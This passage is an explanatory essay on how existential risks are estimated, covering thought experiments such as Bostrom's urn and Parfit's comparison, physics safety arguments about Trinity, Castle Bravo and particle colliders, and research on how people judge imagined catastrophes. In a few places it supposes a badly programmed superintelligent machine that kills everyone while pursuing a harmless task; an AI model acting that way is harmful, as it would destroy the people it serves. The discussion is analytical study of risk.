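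One can just as easily imagine a machine that works on the same problem for an hour, fails, and reports that it has failed. This story does not refute Bostrom's, since different machines could behave differently. The two would conflict only if each were a claim about how advanced machines in general would behave. Supporting either claim would require showing that its premises are true of such machines, which a story cannot do.

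*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), a paper for researchers who study how people use computers, says that people who devise thought experiments choose cases for their relevant features, however unlikely the cases are. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways in which intelligent life might end, in rough order of probability. But he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion, and it cannot have come from the story. Two readers can agree on every step of the story's reasoning and still disagree about how likely it is. If one gives each of the first four premises a 90% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, she will put the whole story at about 66%. If the other gives each of them 30% on the same assumption, he will put it at less than 1%.

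The story refutes the general claim that a machine with a harmless task must itself be harmless. One counterexample is enough, provided that it is really possible. Showing that it is possible takes more than a story that doesn't contradict itself. People could imagine the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere, for example, although this was physically impossible.

### The urn of inventions

Some thought experiments are meant to show how the parts of a problem fit together. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot put a ball back, because it cannot un-invent anything. Destruction here need not mean extinction,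 since the death of 15% of the world's population would meet Bostrom's threshold.

Suppose each new invention has the same chance p of being black, whatever came before it. The chance of drawing no black ball in n draws is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of escaping is about 37% after 100 draws and less than 1% after 500. With a smaller p, the chance falls more slowly, but it still approaches zero if p stays the same and people keep drawing. The urn makes it easy to see that a risk that seems acceptable for one invention may not be acceptable for an endless series.

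This reasoning requires independent draws from an urn whose contents never change, and real inventions are different. An engineered virus that would have been a black ball in 1950 might be a grey one in a world that can produce a new vaccine within weeks. Suppose the first draw has a 1% chance of being black and each draw halves the chance for the next. Even if people went on inventing forever, the total risk would be no more than

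1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

The dependence can also work the other way, if one invention makes several dangerous ones easier. Bostrom acknowledges part of the problem, suggesting that a more realistic urn would have strings between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others.

If the draws were independent, the past would also be more reassuring than Bostrom thinks, just as humanity's long survival is reassuring about natural hazards. If a well-mixed urn had one black ball in every 1,000, the chance of drawing 10,000 balls without finding a black one would be about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who expects much more danger in the coming century has to believe that later inventions differ from earlier ones. The urn shows that the important question is how the risk per invention changes over time, but answering it requires evidence from studying particular technologies.

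### When a new possibility should change a probability

People cannot give the right probability to a danger they have never thought of, so imagining one in a thought experiment can be a good reason to change an estimate. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness down to two diseases, and puts one at 70% and the other at 30%. A colleague then mentions a third that would also explain the symptoms. The doctor should give the third disease some probability, even though she has no new test result.

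In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that in such cases the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the doctor gives the third disease 20%, the others fall to 56% and 24%, still in a ratio of 7 to 3. But the rule does not determine the 20%, and to choose that figure she needs to know how common the disease is and how well it fits the case.

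How much an estimate of extinction risk should change depends on what the estimate already included. Bostrom describes a direct method of listing the ways things could go wrong and adding up their probabilities. Each of his own lists includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined every serious risk.

Suppose a researcher estimates that the dangers on her list have a combined 3% chance of causing human extinction, and somebody describes a new one that she judges to have a 1% chance of killing everyone. If she had made no allowance for dangers missing from her list, her total should rise to about 4%. If she had allowed 2% for them, her total was already 5%. The new danger then moves 1% from the allowance to the list, and the total should stay at 5% unless the discovery suggests that the allowance was too small. That might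 happen if she had expected one serious new danger every ten years and then learned of three in a single year.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about accidents in physics experiments. The disasters people have imagined may all be impossible, but physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so an experiment might cause a disaster nobody has imagined. The evidence for this argument is the record of real discoveries, and imagining disasters only shows why that record matters.

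A new possibility can also remove the reason for a low estimate of risk. Somebody who thinks AI is safe because machines have no hatred should reconsider after reading about Bostrom's calculating machine. But the story is based on the premise that the machine has great power, so it is no evidence against the view that AI is safe because no machine will ever get that much power. A new story about a danger people had already counted should not change their estimate either, though a vivid one may make the danger seem more likely.

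### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit used a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to ask how bad extinction would be. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would end a future that might last a very long time, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

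Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then asked other groups a version of Parfit's question: 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would be more believable.

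Some participants saw a changed version of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The table shows the share who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one.

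| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right about the public. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths, partly because they feel strongly for the victims, and neglect what would come later. The American result for sterility supports this least, because its difference from the result for the plain version could be due to chance.

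The percentages cover only people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, because only they were asked the second question. This matters most for the students. Only 65 of the 99 who saw the plain version gave the expected ranking, and 24 of those agreed with Parfit. That is 37% of the 65 but 24% of the 99, so the students may have been closer to the general public than they appear in the table. Most of the people focused on existential risk probably chose that cause because they already thought extinction was especially bad, so their agreement is not surprising.

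The happy future gave participants a new fact about the imagined world, so they could consistently answer differently. The reminder is more interesting because participants could have worked out for themselves that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from the larger one. It still doubled the share of British participants who agreed with Parfit. In a separate article about the study, Schubert (2019) suggests that people's views on this subject may be especially unstable because most have not thought about it much. That makes answers to the plain version of the question a poor guide to what people would think after reflection. It does not show that Parfit was right, because a majority can be mistaken about value even after reflection.

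None of these answers is evidence about how likely extinction is. Parfit stipulates that each outcome happens, so someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a war that kills everyone can give the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a billion. The answer does affect how much a given probability of extinction should matter. If extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as the smaller catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction deserves as much concern as the certainty of the smaller catastrophe.

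In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people separately how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how important it is to prevent. About two-thirds of their American participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. In one survey, the median American participant said the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

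They also tested an imagined comparison on 1,000 Americans. Before answering, some participants considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to choose between reducing the risk of extinction and spending on things such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the other participants did. So even when answers to an imagined comparison are used only as evidence of what people value, they may be a poor guide to how people would spend money.

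## Calculations used in place of a trial, and the chance that they are wrong

Physicists can sometimes calculate whether an imagined disaster is physically possible, which a thought experiment cannot show. They have tried to do this for experiments too dangerous to attempt without some assurance of safety, such as the first atomic explosion and the first runs of new particle colliders. People might not discover a serious mistake in the calculation until they ran the experiment.

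### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for it to fuse too, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, Compton said that nobody must make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea.

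Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, quickly calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had been completely certain of this by the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, set out the reasoning with Cloyd Marvin and Teller in a report of August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch, which exaggerates the danger. They also exaggerated it by assuming that all the energy released stays in the air nearby.

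The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but by less as the air got hotter. Just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a small region, the particles produced by fusion would escape before heating it, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. This would take all the energy from more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear explosive, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a region that large, the radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons before it escaped, cooling the air further.

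The margin of 1.6 is therefore less worrying than it sounds, because it combines pessimistic assumptions with an unattainable temperature. Even so, the three physicists wrote that a more complicated way of burning remained a distant possibility, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that even if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium as they do, igniting them would require a bomb of 20 million megatons. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily.

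A well-known figure for the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere comes from an interview that Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Horgan reports the figure as slightly less than one in three million, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of it happening. Reasoning like that in the 1946 report could not have produced either figure, because it compares gains and losses of energy and contains no probabilities. To get a probability of disaster from it, somebody would have to judge how likely it was to be wrong.

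### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a large error in another calculation eight years later. Its Castle Bravo test exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* recounts that its scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

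The usual explanation concerns the lithium in the bomb's fuel. Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons easily split lithium-6 to make tritium, which fuses readily. The designers supposedly overlooked that very fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, so most of the fuel was more powerful than they thought.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), two scientists at Los Alamos, say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. An estimate published on the day of the test put its production of tritium at about a seventh of the modern figure, though the estimate covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. But when Los Alamos simulated the bomb with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore got similar results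 with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect a different fault, perhaps in the description of how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

Castle Bravo shows that expert physicists can be wrong by a factor of more than two when they know the stakes are high. An error that large could have eliminated a margin of 1.6. However, the bomb's designers were aiming for accuracy, so their prediction could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately overstated the danger. The explosion proved the prediction wrong but did not reveal which step had failed, and the wrong explanation lasted for decades, even in the laboratory's internal documents.

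### A formula for argument failure

Toby Ord and two colleagues proposed a way to allow for such errors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader also has to consider the possibility of an argument failure, meaning an error in the theory, model or calculation behind the figure. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the formula is

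P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds about one in a billion. The possible flaw therefore accounts for nearly all of the overall risk, which is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure.

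Ord and colleagues use a lower figure of 1 in 1,000 for the risk if the argument is flawed. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Multiple of the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 2 |

The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible. Bethe's "no chance whatever" makes P(X|A) zero, but the second term is still there.

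A small chance of a flaw matters much less when the stated risk is high. If the report's estimate had been 10% instead of one in a billion, applying the figures in the first row of the table would reduce it only to 9.99%. Anyone disputing an estimate like Ord's one in six for the coming century needs a better reason than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake.

### How often scientific work is flawed

An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or somebody has made a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of its theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. Ord and colleagues used the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as their example of a failed model. They attributed its unexpectedly large yield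 to lithium-7, which the bomb's designers had assumed would not react, but that explanation now seems to be mistaken. Mistakes in calculation can be very simple. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

Ord and colleagues also collected some rates of error:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
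- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, although a patient's life could depend on it.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
- Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

These figures make it hard to believe that a long safety argument has less than a one in a billion chance of containing a mistake, but they do not give P(not A) for any particular argument. A physicist calculating whether an experiment could destroy the world has more time to check than a nurse measuring out a dose, and other physicists will probably look for mistakes too.

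Many errors make no difference to the conclusion. If a rounding error changes a risk from 1.0 to 1.1 in a billion, the argument is flawed in a sense, but the catastrophe is hardly more likely. Multiplying the 11% for statistical errors by a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, to get a risk of about 1 in 900, would therefore be a mistake. If P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, includes trivial errors, then P(X|not A), the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, has to be much lower.

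### Colliders and strange matter

Physicists have had to make safety arguments of this kind for particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One worry was that it might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

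A team led by Arnon Dar calculated that the chance was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

*Probing the Improbable* also says that RHIC ran for five years relying on a flawed safety report, until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it to allow for the fact that survivors always find a record of survival. If Thomas is right that survival is good evidence, this correction was unnecessary. So Castle Bravo and RHIC, two of the paper's main examples, are both weaker than they seemed in 2008. That is awkward for the paper, although its general claim about scientific arguments would lead one to expect it.

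### Trials that nature has already run

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised a different worry, that it might create microscopic black holes. It could do so if, as some theories suggest, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger over very short distances. Physicists expect any such black holes to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted. Critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and a black hole stayed inside the Earth, swallowing matter.

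Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the Earth from space. Some collide with particles in the air at energies above 100 TeV, while the LHC reaches at most 14 TeV. Cosmic rays have therefore already made anything the LHC can make, and have done so many times without destroying the Earth.

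This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and would pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their products can be much slower, and the Earth's gravity might hold some of them.

Giddings and Mangano could easily use the survival of the Earth and the Sun as evidence that black holes with an electric charge are safe. Charged particles slow down as they pass through matter, so the Earth would stop the lighter charged black holes that cosmic rays create and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years. Neutral black holes, however, would usually escape from both.

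They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity departs from its usual strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If it is greater, a black hole might consume the Earth sooner, but black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The survival of these stars rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

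Using natural collisions as trials makes the argument less dependent on theories about the inside of a black hole. The argument still requires calculations of how many black holes cosmic rays would create, and how fast they would slow down and grow. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. Some errors would also partly cancel out. If black holes grow more slowly than calculated, the survival of the stars is weaker evidence of safety, but the Earth is also in less danger.

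### How much independent arguments help

Ord and colleagues praise this paper for offering several arguments for safety, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep their charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the calculations about growth and dense stars still apply.

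Suppose three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single mistake defeats all three, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000. The arguments about black holes are partly independent, since the evidence from old white dwarfs does not depend on whether Hawking was right. But one paper presents them all, and evaporation and loss of charge involve similar quantum principles.

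*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. This can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, not the overall risk, because nobody can be that sure a long calculation is correct.

In 2008 Ord and colleagues argued that the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider should not be treated as final. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, the overall risk would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the report was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought that anyone who claimed it was that low should have to justify the claim. They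 also recommended splitting the experts into two teams, one to assess the risk and one to try to show that the danger was real, with repeated rounds of criticism.

### The objection that the second term is a guess

Critics can object that nobody knows P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument might hide a real danger or no danger at all, and there is no record of similar cases to show how often each happens. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give this probability.

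But ignoring the term still involves a guess, because anyone who takes the report's one in a billion as the overall risk is assuming either that the argument cannot be flawed or that the danger would be just as small if it were. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risks, argues more generally that people often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

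A less arbitrary guess is also possible, because P(X|not A) is roughly the risk that a well-informed person would estimate if she had never heard the argument. Suppose the calculations about growth and dense stars are worthless. Four things would still have to happen for the LHC to destroy the Earth: it creates black holes, they do not evaporate, they lose their charge, and at least one stays in the Earth and grows quickly. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 1 in 10,000. This is well below 0.15%, and most physicists would consider 1 in 10 far too high a chance that the black holes do not evaporate.

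A 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw then adds 1 in 100 million to the overall risk, or an expected loss of 65 lives. Ord and colleagues were right to ask for this step but overestimated how hard it would be to supply. The estimate leaves out future generations, whose loss might matter more than the immediate deaths, and any disaster that nobody has thought of.

Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since no argument can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC is different because physicists had described a possible mechanism, though they thought it very unlikely.

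The LHC has collided particles since 2009 without causing a disaster. As with nuclear weapons, such a short record does little to distinguish between very low risks, and it would not establish whether a more powerful machine is safe. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes a proposed 100 TeV collider could make and how many the Earth would capture, and again compared the results with the survival of dense stars.

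## How people judge catastrophes they have only imagined

A physicist estimating the chance that her safety calculation is flawed relies on judgement. So does anyone who puts a single number on the risk of extinction, because they have to decide how much weight to give each model, wargame or near miss. Psychologists have studied how people judge events they can only imagine, mostly using elections, diseases and small bets.

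### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought it more likely than the others did. Students who imagined a good or bad season for a football team showed a similar effect.

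Earlier researchers had found that explaining how an event might happen makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because people construct causes for the event. Carroll suspected a simpler explanation, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. The students already knew that either candidate could win, and imagining one result told them nothing new about the voters, so the exercise should have changed their beliefs very little.

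Imagination can affect behaviour too. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited homeowners who were about to be offered cable television. About 20% of those who heard a description of its benefits later subscribed, compared with about 47% of those who imagined enjoying the benefits themselves.

Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Nuclear war is easy to picture because films have shown it so often, while a slow collapse with several causes is harder. People who try to imagine both may therefore overestimate the chance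 of war and underestimate the chance of collapse.

### Details and parts

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

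An invasion and a suspension of relations together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. But the invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

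A detailed scenario such as AI 2027 can have the same effect on its readers. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before. Every step seems likely, but the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. Counting imagined cases apparently helped people notice that the second group was part of the first.

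Splitting an event into parts also changes how likely it seems. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely a randomly chosen death in the United States was to have a particular cause. Some students judged a broad category, and others judged its parts.

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of the judgements of its parts | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
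| Natural | 58% | 73% | about 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | about 8% |

The estimates for the parts add up to 126%, which is impossible. Splitting the categories raised both estimates, which moved the one for natural deaths closer to the true figure and the one for unnatural deaths further from it. So if a researcher gets a higher total for extinction after listing the ways it could happen, she cannot tell from the increase alone whether the list corrected an underestimate or caused an overestimate, because she has no true figure to compare it with.

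By contrast, people underestimate dangers that are missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, which ended with "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to this last category. Others saw a diagram with several major causes removed. They should have attributed about 47% of failures to the last category, because it now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14%. Readers of a list of extinction hazards probably also give too little weight to the hazards it leaves out.

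### Description and experience

Most people learn about rare disasters from descriptions. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared this with learning by sampling. Half of the 100 participants read the odds of some gambles. The other half could press two on-screen buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid, before making one choice that counted.

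In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled its outcomes. The readers gave the rare loss more weight than the samplers did.

Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in all. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss, and people who never see it are likely to think the button safe.

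Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between description and experience was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and about 7 when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes in almost exactly their true proportions.

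Extinction is an extreme case because nobody's past experience can include it. An official who has worked through thirty calm years is like a participant who has pressed the button thirty times without a loss, and may become as complacent as people who have had a lucky escape. A researcher who spends those years reading about disasters may instead become too alarmed. The experiments do not show how alarmed, because people who read about the gambles were given exact odds they could rely on, whereas nobody can give the official or the researcher the true odds of extinction.

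### Simulated experience

If people learn well from samples and badly from formulas, a computer could supply the samples. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave people seven well-known probability puzzles. One was the birthday problem, which is to find the chance that two people in a group share a birthday. In a group of 25 the chance is 57%, much higher than most people expect. Participants answered from a description of each problem, and also after using a simulator that showed them one random outcome after another. Their answers were far more accurate after the simulations, even among those trained in statistics.

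The simulators were accurate because the puzzles have known answers. A simulator of human extinction would have to use a probability that the programmer chose, so a user who watched a thousand simulated centuries would learn the programmer's opinion of the risk. She could still learn what that opinion implies, such as how quickly a small yearly risk adds up.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging probabilities below 1%. This would supply some of the practice that Burton thinks we lack. Forecasters could learn to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance in a simulation where the correct probability is known, but they would not learn which of the two describes a real hazard.

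### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Many companies and governments write several contrasting scenarios before making a plan. Defenders say this makes people less sure that any one future will happen. Controlled studies have had mixed results.

The best evidence in favour comes from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, in which thousands of people forecast political events and the organisers scored them against what happened. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training worked slightly better. However, the scenario training included warnings about common mistakes, such as giving the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to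 more than 100%, so the experiment did not test the effect of reading or writing stories alone.

People seem to need these warnings. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the tournament, had earlier asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that the exercise inflated their probabilities so much that they added up to well over 100%. It most affected open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, because they found merit in every scenario.

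Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in an experiment with 252 students that scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by the wording of a problem. But Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make their forecasts of demand worse. It seems reasonable to use scenarios to look for possibilities and another method to estimate their probabilities. Both studies were about business decisions and neither involved anything like extinction, so it is uncertain how well either result applies to it.

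Novels and films are scenarios that were not meant as forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) against treating them as examples of what happens. Somebody who mentions *The Terminator* in a debate about AI is citing events that a screenwriter invented to make an exciting film. According to Yudkowsky, replying that real AI will be different doesn't fully escape the problem, because the discussion still starts from the film and considers only small departures from it, while the most likely futures may have nothing in common with the story.

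### How researchers arrive at their numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on catastrophic risks. They found that 45% of these, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument.

They also rated the methods by how well each uses the available evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily small research groups can use it, and how useful its results are. The table gives some of the ratings.

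| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion between experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

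The easiest methods tend to be the worst, which may partly explain why weak estimates are so common. The review makes clear that the ratings are themselves informal opinions.

Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if the errors are independent. Surveys often take place at conferences, where people have been talking to one another. Even the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody will build a superintelligent machine, and the chance that it would then kill everyone:

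| | Machine is built | It kills everyone if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The median answer to each of the first two questions is 50%, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the median estimate for both events happening is 9%. A report could present either figure as the view of the same three people.

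Beard and colleagues recommend using structured methods more, such as the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The questioner can also influence experts' answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to deny that it could happen. After he challenged them to name a fundamental reason why not and asked them to imagine what such a disease would be like, only one still called it impossible.

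Manheim's questions may have corrected a thoughtless refusal, since it is hard to be certain that no such disease could arise. But Carroll made an election result seem likelier by similarly asking people to imagine it. The method is more reliable for learning whether experts can rule something out than how probable they think it is.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest structured attempt to estimate extinction risk ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with others in their group, and later with members of the other group. The organisers paid bonuses for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

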